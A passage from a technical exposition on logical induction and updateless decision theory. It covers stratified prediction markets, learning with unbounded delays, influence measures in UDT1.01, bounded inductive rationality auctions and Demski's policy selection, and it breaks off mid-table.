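On day 10, the market's expectation of $U$ is the price of a bundle containing a tenth of a share in each of the ten sentences "$U > 0$", "$U > 0.1$", and so on up to "$U > 0.9$". If $U$ turns out to be 0.73, eight of the sentences are true and the bundle pays 80 cents. With more sentences, the payment gets closer to $U$.

Suppose a share in $U$, the agent's utility, costs 40 cents today, and let $V$ be the price of the same share on some later day. $V$ is the output of a computation, so traders can bet on it today too. Suppose a share in $V$ costs 55 cents, so the market's forecast of the later price is 15 cents above today's price. A trader can then buy a share in $U$ and sell a share in $V$. On the later day, it sells its share in $U$ for $V$ dollars, which is exactly what it owes on the share in $V$. The table shows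 two possible values of $V$.

| Trade | Today | Later, if V is 0.20 | Later, if V is 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| buys a share in U, sells it later | −0.40 | +0.20 | +0.90 |
| sells a share in V, settles it later | +0.55 | −0.20 | −0.90 |
| total | +0.15 | 0 | 0 |

The trader gains 15 cents whatever $V$ is. If a standard inductor kept making this mistake, the trader could exploit the inductor, so in the long run an inductor's present expectations match those it expects to hold later. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* compares this to an ordinary Bayesian, whose beliefs today are an average of the beliefs it expects to hold after seeing more evidence.

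The trader can't make this bet in the stratified market. A sentence about $V$ has to describe $U$, the market and the later day, so it is longer than the corresponding sentence about $U$ and belongs on a higher level. The trader buys $U$ because $U$ is cheaper than $V$, so its order for a shorter sentence depends on the price of a longer one.

On the higher level, the trader may still compare the two prices and sell a share in $V$. But without a share in $U$ to balance it, the sale is a gamble. The trader gains 35 cents if $V$ is 0.20 and loses 35 cents if $V$ is 0.90.

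The trader could also buy $U$ and sell $V$ every day without looking at either price. These orders are within the rules and would make money if $V$ always cost more than $U$. But if $V$ is sometimes cheaper, they lose money on those days, and the trader cannot know in time which one to buy.

For this reason, the rule about prices doesn't affect every argument in the same way. Coherence in the limit concerns fixed sentences whose prices converge. If the limiting price of "$\phi$ or $\psi$" is too low compared with those of $\phi$ and $\psi$, the daily price is also too low from some day on. The traders that Garrabrant and colleagues use to prove coherence simply place the same orders every day after that, without consulting any prices, so the rule allows them. (They might still run out of money. The bank pays only for proved sentences, and Appel doesn't show that traders could go on betting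 on sentences that are never settled.)

The rule does more damage when traders have to compare prices across an endless sequence of new sentences, because the direction of the mistake may vary from sentence to sentence. In one of the simplest strategies in *Logical Induction*, a trader compares the prices of $\phi$ and "not not $\phi$", buys the cheaper one and sells the other. The trader can't do this if the market sorts sentences by length, because the double negation is two symbols longer.

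Appel wanted to use a bet of the forbidden kind in the theory of UDT1.01. He had an argument that if an agent considers using a certain algorithm in some situation, the resulting change in expected utility should equal the expected value of a complicated formula, because otherwise a trader could make a guaranteed profit. This was meant to show that the agent would want to rewrite itself to optimise the formula. But the trader would have to use information about later situations to trade shares in present expected utility. Appel reports that this problem remains unsolved.

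### Merging the lower levels

A designer could recover some of these bets by putting all sentences of up to, for example, 200 symbols on a single level. Traders could then compare $U$ and $V$ whenever the sentences about both are short enough. Suppose a sentence about the agent's utility takes 60 symbols, and each observation in a description of a later situation adds one. The market could then keep the agent's present expected utility consistent with its expected utility after at most 140 observations.

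However many levels the designer merges, the merged level must stop at some sentence length, because each level may contain only finitely many sentences. Letting every order use the prices of sentences up to ten symbols longer doesn't solve this, because each price could then depend on an endless chain of others. Merging the levels in blocks of 200 avoids the endless chain, but an order for a sentence of 200 symbols still can't use the price of a sentence of 201.

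Merging also makes prices harder to calculate. In the bit-sequence example, merging the three lowest levels would require a program to find 999 prices together.

Appel thinks some cutoff is unavoidable for an agent with limited computing power, which can look only finitely far ahead when it estimates its prospects. Such an agent might put its expected utility at 40 cents overall, yet give estimates that average 55 cents when asked about each situation it could later face. Thinking about a particular situation may make it realise that things will probably go well there, but this can't change the original estimate.

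### Money lost to infinity

The *tail* consists of the infinitely many sentences beyond any given level. To influence prices there, a trader has to carry money up to those sentences, and it has to choose the amount before it sees their prices.

Suppose a trader starts day 1 with a dollar and never bets, because every sentence is priced correctly. On each level, it leaves half of its remaining money and carries the other half up, so it leaves 50 cents on level 1, 25 cents on level 2, 12.5 cents on level 3, and so on. These amounts add up to a dollar, so the trader loses nothing. It can leave the money there on later days and always have something to bet with on every level. But it reaches level 11 with less than a tenth of a cent.

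The trader could take more money to the higher levels by leaving less on the lower ones. The table compares three rules for the fraction it leaves on level $k$.

| Fraction left on level k | Reaches level 10 | Reaches level 100 | Reaches level 10,000 | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.2 cents | almost nothing | almost nothing | nothing |
| 1/(k + 1) | 10 cents | 1 cent | 0.01 cents | nothing |
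| 1/(k + 1)² | 55 cents | 50.5 cents | 50.005 cents | 50 cents |

Under the last rule, the trader leaves a quarter of its dollar on level 1, a ninth of the remainder on level 2, and so on. It carries more than 50 cents past every level. Since it never leaves those 50 cents on any level, it can't pick them up the next day.

The bank can't safely lend the trader 50 cents, even when the trader hasn't spent its money, because the bank can check only finitely many levels and can't rule out that the trader wasted the money on a higher one. If the bank lent anyway, it could end up repeatedly replacing the losses of bad traders. The proof that no trader can exploit a standard inductor relies on the traders having only a finite amount of money between them, so the bank has to assume that the trader has wasted the money.

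The market can't exclude the traders that lose money in this way, because no algorithm can identify them all. Suppose a trader runs some program and moves its whole dollar up one level with each step. If the program stops, the trader leaves the dollar on the level it has reached; otherwise, it loses the dollar. Identifying all the traders that lose money this way would therefore again mean determining which programs stop.

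### Why a more patient trader can misprice the tail

A trader that recovers all its money can't protect the whole tail. The amounts it leaves on the levels add up to its budget, so for any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a level beyond which it has less than $\varepsilon$ in total. Another trader can save its money for those levels and outbid it there.

Suppose that each level has a sentence that a careful trader values at 50 cents and a careless one values at 99 cents. The careful trader starts with a dollar and leaves half of its money on each level. The careless trader starts with only one cent, but leaves the fraction $1/(k+1)$ on level $k$. Let $a$ and $b$ be the amounts with which they reach a level, and suppose that at price $x$ they order $a(0.50 - x)$ and $b(0.99 - x)$ shares. The orders cancel when

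$$x = \frac{0.50\,a + 0.99\,b}{a + b}.$$

| Level | Careful trader has | Careless trader has | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 cents | 1 cent | 0.50 |
| 5 | 6.25 cents | 0.2 cents | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.195 cents | 0.1 cents | 0.67 |
| 15 | 0.0061 cents | 0.067 cents | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.00019 cents | 0.05 cents | 0.99 |

The careless trader has a hundredth of the careful trader's money, but it largely determines the price from about level 15 on. If its valuations are wrong, it will lose money as proofs arrive. But on any given day the deductive process has settled only finitely many sentences, so there are always higher levels where the careless trader's mistakes haven't cost it anything yet.

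The careful trader could leave less money on the lower levels. But for every rule that lets a trader recover all of its money, there is another that also lets it recover everything while moving more to the distant levels, and a careless trader could use that second rule.

A trader willing to lose money can do better for a short time. For example, it could carry ten cents past every level. At sufficiently high levels, this is more than any trader that recovers all its money can bring. But it would lose the ten cents each time, so with a dollar and no profits it could do this on only ten days.

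### How far and how often

A trader that has carried money up can also get it back by buying shares in a long sentence that is obviously true. Suppose that on day $m$ a trader looks for mispriced sentences on all levels up to $2^m$. It then spends whatever it has left on a tautology of $2^m$ symbols. If the deductive process reveals theorems with proofs of at most $n$ characters on day $n$, it can't reveal this sentence before day $2^m$. The bank pays the trader once the sentence appears, and the trader starts again. (For simplicity, assume that the sentence appears on day $2^m$ and the bank pays at once.)

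If the trader is first active on day 2, it is next active on days 4, 16 and 65,536, and then not until day $2^{65{,}536}$, a number with 19,729 digits. On day 16 it can correct the prices of sentences with up to 65,536 symbols, but then it has no money to correct anything for the next 65,519 days. Appel's own example uses the Ackermann function, which grows far faster than $2^m$, so that trader can correct the prices of much longer sentences but has to wait much longer between corrections.

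A trader that doesn't go as far gets its money back sooner.

| Highest level, and day of repayment | Active days up to day 65,536 | Number of active days |
|---|---|---|
| 2m | 2, 4, 8, 16, … , 65,536 | 16 |
| m² | 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 | 5 |
| 2^m | 2, 4, 16, 65,536 | 4 |

The trader could instead divide its money to have some for every day. With the rule $2^m$, however, it cannot reuse anything it spends from day 16 onward until at least day 65,536. A trader with one dollar would have to spread it over 65,520 days, at about 0.0015 cents a day. Traders can therefore spend a substantial amount on very distant sentences on a few days, or a tiny amount on many days.

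How long the trader waits to get its money back depends on the deductive process. If the process revealed long tautologies earlier, the money would come back earlier. But to calculate the trader's budget at the lowest level the next day, the program would first have to find prices on all the levels the trader had visited. Even short sentences would then take much more computation to price.

Traders in a standard inductor also have to wait for proofs, but the consequences are less serious. Garrabrant and colleagues show that an inductor learns the right probability for an unpredictable sequence by using a trader that never holds more than one share in total in sentences that may still be unsettled. The trader can't always check quickly whether a sentence has been settled, so it runs the slow check for a limited number of steps and treats the sentence as unsettled if the check hasn't finished.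 It buys only when a price is too low. If prices were too low by some fixed margin on infinitely many days, the trader would keep finding such days after earlier bets had paid out and would make unlimited profits, so prices can be that low on only finitely many days.

This argument relies on the trader keeping its money until it sees a price that is too low. In the stratified market, the trader has to carry its money to a distant level before it can respond to prices there. If those prices are right, it makes no profit and still has to wait to get its money back. The market could therefore have good prices whenever this trader arrives and bad prices while it waits, and the trader couldn't exploit the bad ones.

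Appel is "pretty much positive" that a guarantee of roughly this form is still possible: for any constant $c > 0$, in the limit, the market can price sentences of up to $cn$ symbols well on day $n$. Appel believes that this extends from $cn$ to any polynomial in $n$, but doesn't remember the exact theorem about the trade-off and gives no proof. The table shows that a proof would need more than a single trader that commits all of its money each time, since even a trader that reaches only level $2m$ is inactive on most days.

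If Appel is right, the stratified market has a substantial advantage over a standard inductor. With $c = 5$, it would eventually have good prices on day $n$ for every sentence of up to $5n$ symbols. The number of such sentences grows exponentially with $n$, whereas a standard inductor's list grows only polynomially. Appel compares this to a planning horizon. Someone who discounts the future at a constant rate looks about the same distance ahead each day, but the market's horizon gets longer as time passes.

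Infinitely many sentences would still be beyond the horizon. On day 100, the guarantee with $c = 5$ couldn't cover a question about a digit of π whose position takes a thousand digits to write. The guarantee also holds only in the limit, so even the prices of short sentences could still be bad on day 100.

### Learning from answers that arrive later and later

Long delays also cause problems for learners that don't use a market. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, studied how to use the results of small computations to predict the results of computations too large to run. For example, someone might run a physics simulator on many small environments, then predict where a ball will end up in a large one. The learner makes a sequence of predictions and finds out later whether each was right, with no upper limit on the delay.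 It has to work out which forecasters in a pool to trust. The paper mainly covers random outcomes, so that each prediction has a correct probability.

Their main example uses fair coins. The forecasters make one prediction about the first coin, ten about the second, a hundred about the third, and so on. They must make all their predictions about a coin before seeing how it landed. The penalty for each prediction is the square of its error. A forecaster that always gives heads a probability of 50% loses 0.25 per prediction, and none can expect to lose less. A gambler that is always certain of heads loses nothing on each prediction if the coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails. The table shows how the total losses of these two might develop.

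| Coin | Predictions | Result | Total loss at 50% | Total loss of gambler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | tails | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | tails | 2.75 | 11 |
| 3 | 100 | tails | 27.75 | 111 |
| 4 | 1,000 | heads | 277.75 | 111 |
| 5 | 10,000 | tails | 2,777.75 | 10,111 |

The gambler is wrong about the first three coins, but one lucky guess about the fourth puts it ahead. If the pool also contains a gambler that always bets on tails, one of the two will look much better than the 50% forecaster after guessing a coin correctly. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor show that every learner's regret, meaning its total loss minus that of the best forecaster in the pool, will be at least 15% of the maximum possible loss infinitely often, so its average regret can't tend to zero. Giving later predictions less weight solves the problem for these coins, but fails if the number of predictions about each coin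 grows fast enough.

Their solution is an algorithm called EvOp. It compares two forecasters on a prediction only if the result of their last comparison is already in. It also skips predictions on which the two roughly agree. In the table, this leaves five comparisons, one for each coin, instead of 11,111. On those five, the 50% forecaster loses 1.25 and the gambler loses 4. EvOp scores each forecaster by its worst result against any rival, with small adjustments that include a penalty for forecasters far down its list. It then copies the forecaster with the best score. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor prove that if some forecaster in the pool makes the best possible predictions on a subsequence, and the results always arrive eventually, EvOp's losses on that subsequence converge to that forecaster's.

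EvOp may learn extremely slowly. If the result of a prediction made on day $m$ arrives on day $2^m$, EvOp can make a new comparison only on about days 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, the days when the patient trader is active. More generally, let $g(t)$ be a bound on when the result of prediction $t$ arrives, and $h(t)$ a bound on how long after time $t$ the forecasters take to disagree again. For a finite pool, applying $g$ and then $h$ repeatedly gives a bound on the time EvOp needs to settle on the best forecaster. The number of repetitions grows with the logarithm of one over the permitted chance of failure. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor describe such bounds as very weak.

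Once EvOp has identified the best forecaster, it can copy that forecaster's predictions every day, but a trader in the stratified market can't reuse its money until that money returns. Long delays therefore slow learning, but they don't by themselves prevent a learner from making good predictions on most days. The conflict between how far and how often prices are good also depends on how money moves through the levels.

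Standard logical inductors can learn from rare evidence and apply it every day, too. Garrabrant and colleagues adapt the coin example by replacing the coins with the parities of very distant digits of π, and cite the work on unbounded delays to justify their approach. They test whether the sentences look random by giving each day $i$ a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to infinity, and measuring how often the sentences are true under that weighting. To stop one large group of identical outcomes from dominating, they consider only weightings that satisfy

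$$\sum_{i=n}^{f(n)} w_i \le C$$

for every $n$, where $f(n)$ is a later day and $C$ is a constant. For example, if $f(n) = 2^n$, a weighting could count only days 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on, since no interval from $n$ to $2^n$ contains more than two of them. If half the sentences are true in the long run under every such weighting that an efficient program can construct from the market's prices, the price of the $n$-th sentence on day $n$ converges to 50 cents. This holds for the whole sequence, including all the days that a particular weighting leaves out.

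However, EvOp doesn't solve the problem of early beliefs about mathematics. Its guarantee applies only if the pool contains an optimal forecaster. Otherwise, EvOp isn't guaranteed to find the best one available. Applying the result to fixed mathematical facts would require a definition of what it means for a sequence to look random to forecasters with limited computing time, and Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor didn't know of a satisfactory one. If the predictions are about the outputs of arbitrary programs, some results never arrive, so the delay has no finite bound. There is also no reason to expect EvOp's probabilities for a statement and its negation to add up to 1, whereas a logical inductor's do in the limit.

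It is unclear whether every method of forming early beliefs about late sentences has problems like those of the stratified market. Appel has "a vague sense", but no proof, that almost any approach would meet the same obstacles in another form. The coin example partly supports this suspicion by showing that long delays can mislead even a learner without money or levels. But the example rules out only low average regret, and EvOp meets a different standard of success.

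## When an agent should stop following its early beliefs

If some early beliefs about distant sentences are bound to be bad, an updateless agent could get stuck with a foolish commitment forever. But bad beliefs do no harm in situations where the agent has no reason to consult them. Appel's series on UDT1.01 includes a tool for working out when the agent does have a reason, by comparing how likely a situation looked from the start with how much the agent's action there seemed to affect the start.

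### Environments in which effects add up

A *situation* is the record of everything the agent has observed so far, and a policy gives each action a probability in each situation. When the environment contains a predictor like Omega, the agent's next observation can depend on its whole policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise. Appel therefore treats an environment as a function that takes a situation and a complete policy and returns probabilities for the next observation.

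These functions can be very complicated. The earlier example of ten choices between two actions allowed $2^{1023}$ policies, and a full description of the environment might need separate numbers for each one. For simplicity, Appel assumes that the environment is *locally affine*, meaning each probability is a constant plus a weighted sum of the agent's action probabilities. Changing the action in one situation then has the same effect whatever the agent does in other situations.

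Suppose there are two actions and two observations, both labelled 0 and 1. Let $f(s)$ be the probability that the agent takes action 1 in situation $s$. In a locally affine environment, the probability that observation 1 follows situation $b$ is

$$e(b, f) = c_b + \sum_s w_b(s)\, f(s).$$

If the agent always takes action 0, every $f(s)$ is zero and the probability is $c_b$. If it switches to action 1 in situation $s$ alone, the probability changes by $w_b(s)$, and it would change by the same amount under any other policy. The sign of $w_b(s)$ shows which observation action 1 makes more likely. Its size,

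$$m_b(s) = |w_b(s)|,$$

is the influence of $s$ on $b$, and the function $m_b$ is called the *influence measure* of $b$. If $m_b(s) = 0.03$, switching actions in $s$ changes the probability of what follows $b$ by three percentage points. For the agent with ten choices, about a million numbers now describe the whole environment.

Counterfactual mugging has this form. Action 1 is paying when the coin lands heads, and observation 1 after tails is receiving the reward. The probability of the reward after tails is $f(\text{heads})$, so the heads situation has an influence of 1 on the tails situation.

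Many other environments are not locally affine, but Appel approximates them by choosing a default policy and measuring the effect of small changes to it, just as a tangent approximates a curve. Far from the default policy, the approximation can produce "probabilities" below 0 or above 1. Appel calls an environment *strongly* locally affine if the formula gives valid probabilities for every policy.

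Even then, expected utility need not be affine. In Appel's Surprise Game, an agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster, which is worth 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The monster is prepared with probability $p$, where $p$ is the agent's own probability of fighting. Each observation's probability is affine, but the expected utility is

$$0.5(1-p) + p(1-p) = 0.5 + 0.5p - p^2,$$

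which is highest at $p = 1/4$. In more complicated games of this kind, the best action in one situation can depend on the policy in others, so UDT1.0, which chooses one action at a time, may still miss the best policy. Influence measures help to identify which early beliefs control a decision, but they don't remove the need for coordination.

### Comparing a situation's probability with its influence

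An action can affect an earlier event if a predictor foresaw the action. Suppose a predictor decides, before the agent's first observation, whether to give the agent a good start, based on what the agent would do in some much later situation $s$. Then $s$ has influence on the starting point, and we write this influence as $m_\varnothing(s)$.

Let $p(s)$ be the probability, judged from the start, that the agent will ever reach $s$, and let utility run from 0 to 1. The ordinary consequences of acting in $s$ matter only if the agent gets there, so from the start they are worth at most $p(s)$. The effect through the first observation is worth at most $m_\varnothing(s)$. By Appel's rule of thumb, the agent's decision mostly concerns its present situation if $p(s)$ is much larger than $m_\varnothing(s)$, and mostly concerns its early commitment if $p(s)$ is much smaller.

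For example, suppose the agent has made ten yes-or-no observations, and every possible sequence looked equally likely at the start. One action would improve its present prospects by 0.5. Its early self thought the other action would secure a good first observation, worth 1.

| | Weak influence | Strong influence |
|---|---|---|
| Early probability of the situation | 0.00098 | 0.00098 |
| Value of the better local action, seen from the start | 0.00049 | 0.00049 |
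| Influence on the first observation | 0.00001 | 0.03 |
| Agent follows | present prospects | early commitment |

In the last column, the commitment would outweigh the agent's present prospects even if they were entirely at stake. The figure of 0.03 is an early belief about a situation the early self had barely considered. If the early self assigned the same influence to every situation, the commitment could outweigh anything at stake locally from the sixth observation on, because each observation halves $p(s)$. Evidence that the commitment is foolish wouldn't release the agent from it, because the agent uses its early beliefs to decide whether the commitment matters.

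The comparison gives only upper limits, so it can't settle close cases. In counterfactual mugging, the heads situation has an early probability of 1/2. Its influence on the tails situation is 1, but tails also has a probability of 1/2, so the two sides of the comparison are equal. The agent pays because the $100 reward exceeds the $10 cost. More generally, an action can influence many earlier points and other branches. Appel adds up these influences, weighting each by the probability of the situation it affects.

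### Outgrowing an early self

An agent that sometimes defers to a badly informed early self may do little harm if it does so less and less often. Let $h$ be an infinite sequence of observations and $h_{1:i}$ its first $i$ entries. Appel's proposed condition is that for every such $h$ and every early situation $b$,

$$\limsup_{n \to \infty} \frac1n \sum_{i=0}^{n} \frac{m_b(h_{1:i})}{p(h_{1:i})} = 0.$$

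Under the rule of thumb, the agent defers to its early self at $b$ only when the ratio in the sum is at least 1. The number of times it defers is therefore at most the sum, and the formula makes how often it defers approach zero. The table shows three ways influence could shrink if all observations are fair coin tosses, so that each record of $i$ observations has probability $2^{-i}$.

| Influence of each record of i observations | Ratio | Average ratio, first 100 | Average ratio, first 10,000 |
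|---|---|---|---|
| 4^(−i) | 2^(−i) | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 2^(−i) / i | 1/i | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 2^(−i) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two satisfy the condition and the third doesn't. In the second row, the influences of all situations add up to infinity, so a finite total isn't necessary to satisfy the condition.

The condition applies to each early self separately. It would allow an agent to defer every day to its self of the day before, because the agent would defer to each one only once. This seems acceptable, since yesterday's self knows almost as much as today's.

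Appel presents the formula as something one might try to prove about an updateless agent design, not as an established property of UDT1.01. Appel also suggests variants, such as requiring the condition only for histories that the true environment produces with probability 1, or requiring the average to shrink at a certain rate.

### An environment that rewards only one policy

Suppose an agent gives some probability to an environment that rewards it for following one exact policy and punishes it harshly if it would ever deviate. The agent may then follow that policy forever. Observations that seem to rule out the environment don't change this, because an updateless agent can always suppose that it is in a counterfactual situation and that deviating there would make things go badly at the start. Appel responds that "unfalsifiable beliefs should only be able to make bounded demands".

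In this environment, let action 1 be the required action in every situation, and suppose the agent gets a good start with probability equal to the product of all the $f(s)$. An agent that always obeys is certain to get the good start, but one that would disobey in any situation never gets it. If the agent always obeys, a small reduction in any one $f(s)$ lowers the probability of a good start by the same amount. The influence is therefore 1 in every situation, however many there are.

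The tangent approximation to this environment isn't strongly locally affine. It gives a good start a probability of 0 if the agent would disobey in one situation, but −1 if it would disobey in two. Strong local affineness rules this out by limiting the total influence on any point $b$. Consider the policy that takes action 1 wherever $w_b(s)$ is positive and action 0 elsewhere, and the opposite policy. The first gives the highest possible value of $e(b,f)$ and the second gives the lowest. Both values must lie between 0 and 1, and the difference between them is the sum of all the influences, so

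$$\sum_s m_b(s) \le 1.$$

The environment can still make large demands in a few situations or small demands in many, but not large demands everywhere. This also limits how often the agent expects to defer. If the agent defers to the starting point only in situations where $m_\varnothing(s)$ exceeds $p(s)$, the expected number of deferrals is the sum of $p(s)$ over those situations, which is less than the total influence and therefore at most 1.

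This is an assumption about which environments an agent should take seriously. The environment that rewards one exact policy is consistent, and a powerful enough predictor could create it. Appel compares the restriction to the "no traps" assumption in learning theory, which excludes environments where a single mistake does permanent damage. A learner needs some such assumption because it has to make mistakes to learn.

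A limit on total influence also doesn't protect the agent in every history. Suppose the early self thinks that its observations are fair coin tosses, but assigns an influence of $1/(i(i+1))$ to the record of $i$ ones in a row and none to any other record, so that the influences add up to 1. If the agent observes only ones, the record's influence exceeds its probability from the fifth observation on, and the agent defers forever. The early self expected only 1/16 of a deferral because it considered such a history very unlikely, but an early self with poor beliefs may consider the actual history very unlikely.

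### Why market prices do not limit influence

UDT1.01 was meant to get its estimates of influence from a logical inductor, but a trader in the inductor can move a price a long way while risking almost nothing.

Suppose the market sells shares that pay out a situation's true influence, and that this influence is zero in a million situations. A mischievous trader values each share at 3 cents and orders $a(0.03 - x)$ shares at a price of $x$ dollars. If no one else trades, the price is 3 cents for any positive $a$, however small, and no money changes hands. If a sceptical trader orders $\frac{a}{10}(0 - x)$ shares, the price is still about 2.7 cents. With $a = 0.001$, the mischievous trader pays less than a ten-millionth of a dollar per situation. It can therefore spend about 7 cents in total to make the market assign the million situations a combined influence of more than 27,000, although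 the limit in a strongly locally affine environment is 1.

In a standard inductor, this trader would eventually lose its money if the shares paid out and it kept making the same mistake. But an updateless agent may use one day's prices for as long as it exists, long after the market has corrected them. Distant sentences in the stratified market are especially vulnerable to such mistakes because a trader can set their prices with a tiny fraction of a cent.

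### Making traders pay to claim influence

As a remedy, Appel proposes setting influence by auction. A trader would have to put up 3 cents to claim that a situation has an influence of 0.03, and any refund would come only the next day. A trader with one dollar could make this claim about at most 33 situations. If all the traders together had two dollars, the influences in that day's belief state could not add up to more than 2, however many situations there were. The refund wouldn't weaken this limit, because the day's beliefs would already be fixed when it arrived.

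The limit would also apply to distant situations. Because the claims have a finite total, the influence claimed beyond a high enough level must be arbitrarily small. An agent far in the future would then find that its earliest selves had worthless beliefs about its situation, but also that they had claimed its actions there hardly affected them. It could safely ignore them and consult a later self. The aim is to make bad beliefs about the tail harmless without having to correct them.

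Appel calls the details of the auction "quite tricky and currently unsolved", though probably not impossible. One missing piece is a rule for what the winning bidder gets back. An ordinary bet pays out when someone proves the sentence. Influence is the difference between what happens under two actions, and the agent takes only one of them, so the market would need another way to tell honest claims from mischievous ones.

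A limit on the total also isn't enough to satisfy Appel's condition for every history. A trader with a dollar could bid $1/(i(i+1))$ dollars on each record of $i$ ones and recreate the earlier example. The limit would also apply to true claims. An agent facing a thousand separate counterfactual muggings has a thousand situations with an influence of 1, each on a different reward. If traders had only two dollars between them to support these claims, the auction would miss nearly all of them. A separate auction for each affected situation would avoid this, but someone would have to specify how traders divide their money between the auctions.

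### Bounded inductive rationality

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives a complete construction in which an auction controls an agent's estimates. It addresses a simpler problem than Appel's. In each round, the agent sees a finite set of options, chooses one, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The construction never has to specify what reward the other options would have given.

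The agent learns from a list of *hypotheses*. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent a *boundedly rational inductive agent* (BRIA) if it meets two requirements:

1. **No overestimation.** The average of its estimates minus its rewards has a limit no higher than zero.
2. **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations. In those tests, the hypothesis must have fallen short of its promises by a total that grows without limit, measured at the times when the agent rejects it.

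The agent can't meet the first requirement by being pessimistic, because it would then violate the second if a hypothesis predicted slightly better results and proved correct.

To build such an agent, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and collects the reward, and its bid becomes the agent's estimate of that reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, such as $1/(n i^2)$ dollars for hypothesis $i$ in round $n$. Each hypothesis's allowance adds up without limit over time, so a bad start can't exclude it forever, but the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero.

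Suppose that in round $t$ the agent can take either 60 cents or a prize that pays one dollar if the $2^t$-th binary digit of π is 1. A cautious hypothesis recommends the 60 cents and promises 60 cents. An optimistic hypothesis recommends the prize and always promises a dollar. If the digits are unpredictable, the prize is worth 50 cents on average. Once the cautious hypothesis can afford its full bid, the optimistic one has to bid at least 60 cents to win, so it loses at least 10 cents per win on average. If the optimistic hypothesis is first on the list, its allowance over a million rounds is about $14.40, enough for roughly 144 such losses. The agent keeps testing it, but more and more rarely.

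The same accounting limits overestimation. Hypotheses can't bid more than they have, so the winning bids can't exceed the rewards by more than the total allowances, which come to less than $24 in the first million rounds. Appel wants this kind of protection for influence. But in a BRIA's auction only the winner pays, and the agent makes one decision at a time. To limit influence, Appel's auction would have to tie up bids on a vast number of situations at once.

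Oesterheld and colleagues prove several results about these agents:

- **Cost.** If every hypothesis runs within some time limit, a program can run the agent in only slightly more time, by a factor that grows as slowly as one likes. A logical inductor's search for prices is vastly more expensive. Except in trivial cases, the agent can't run within the hypotheses' own limit, because some hypothesis could then predict its choice and always recommend something else.
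- **Guaranteed rewards.** If an efficient program can always identify an option that pays at least a certain amount, the agent's long-run average is at least the average of those amounts.
- **Unpredictable rewards.** The same holds for an option whose rewards look random, with known averages, to anyone with the agent's computing power. An agent can therefore learn to value bets on distant digits of π correctly.
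- **Games.** Two such agents playing each other can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives both more than they could secure alone with a fixed action. In a prisoner's dilemma, this includes cooperation. The theorem shows that suitable agents exist, not that every pair will cooperate.

All these guarantees hold only in the limit, so, like the logical induction criterion, they don't make the estimates on any particular early day reliable. The criterion is also myopic, because it concerns only the reward for the present decision and not that decision's influence on other situations.

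In Garrabrant's problem with the hidden bit, for example, a BRIA can't keep following the best policy, which is to choose 5 after a 0 and 10 after a 1. If it did, and the predictor expected it to, it would earn 0.0575 on average. A hypothesis could then recommend 10 in both cases, promising 0.010 when the bit is 0 and 0.110 when it is 1. These promises would hold whenever the agent tested them, so it would have to raise its estimates to at least those amounts, which average 0.060. That is more than the 0.0575 it earns, and a BRIA can't keep overestimating its rewards.

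The criterion also doesn't make an agent's estimates cohere in the way a logical inductor's probabilities do, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version could. They suggest in a footnote that combinatorial auctions, where bidders make offers for packages of items, could let an agent optimise across several decisions, but they don't develop the idea.

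## Other ways to act on earlier mathematical beliefs

Unlike a BRIA, an agent that chooses whole policies could keep following the best policy in Garrabrant's hidden-bit problem. If its early self only had to choose a general rule and could leave the details for later, it wouldn't need detailed early beliefs about every distant sentence.

### Choosing a rule on an earlier day

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, describes an agent that faces an endless sequence of decision problems, the $n$-th of them on day $n$. To solve problem $n$, the agent goes back to its inductor's belief state from a much earlier day, $f(n)$, and uses it to choose a policy. A policy here is a program that reads the later belief state $P_n$ and outputs an action. The agent then runs this program on $P_n$. It can still use what it has learned since the early day, but only in the way its early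 beliefs recommend. With $m = f(n)$, it chooses

$$\arg\max_p\ E_m\big[U(x) \mid f(x) = m \text{ and the policy for problem } x \text{ is } p\big].$$

The early belief state may contain no sentence about problem $n$, because the number $n$ may take too long to write down. The formula therefore refers to an unspecified problem $x$, and the agent assumes only that the early day of $x$ is $m$. For example, let $f(n)$ be the base-10 logarithm of $n$, rounded down. Then day 12 is the early day for every problem from the trillionth up to, but not including, the ten-trillionth. On day 12 the agent can choose one policy for all nine trillion problems without assigning a probability to a sentence about any particular one.

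Suppose that in problem $n$, Omega plays counterlogical mugging with the $n$-th digit of π. By day $n$ the agent has computed that the digit is even, so an agent that acts on $P_n$ directly keeps its $10. On the early day, $x$ could be any of a vast number of digits, about half of them odd. If the early beliefs reflect this, the agent chooses a policy of paying. The policy can still depend on other things the agent learns. For example, it might require payment only if $P_n$ gives a probability above 90% that Omega would have kept its side of the bargain.

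Policy selection also helps with predictors that know less than the agent. Suppose a predictor runs its inductor only until day $g(n)$, which is earlier than day $n$. The agent can take a closed box alone or also take a smaller sum beside it, and the predictor puts money in the box in proportion to its confidence that the agent will take only the box. By day $n$ the agent can calculate what is in the box, and would gain by taking both. But if the agent chooses its policy on a day $f(n)$ sufficiently earlier than $g(n)$, the predictor can work out which policy it chose, so the agent's early beliefs favour taking only the box.

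### How early the early day should be

Demski argues that the agent learns to pay Omega as long as the market on day $f(n)$ isn't powerful enough to compute the digit. The table compares three choices of $f$ for the trillionth digit. The third column is for a trader that may run for $m^3$ steps on day $m$, and the last column assumes, as an example, that the inductor's beliefs become sensible on day one million.

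| f(n) | Early day for the trillionth digit | Steps for one trader | First problem with sensible early beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| square root of n | 1,000,000 | 10^18 | 10^12 |
| fourth root of n | 1,000 | 10^9 | 10^24 |
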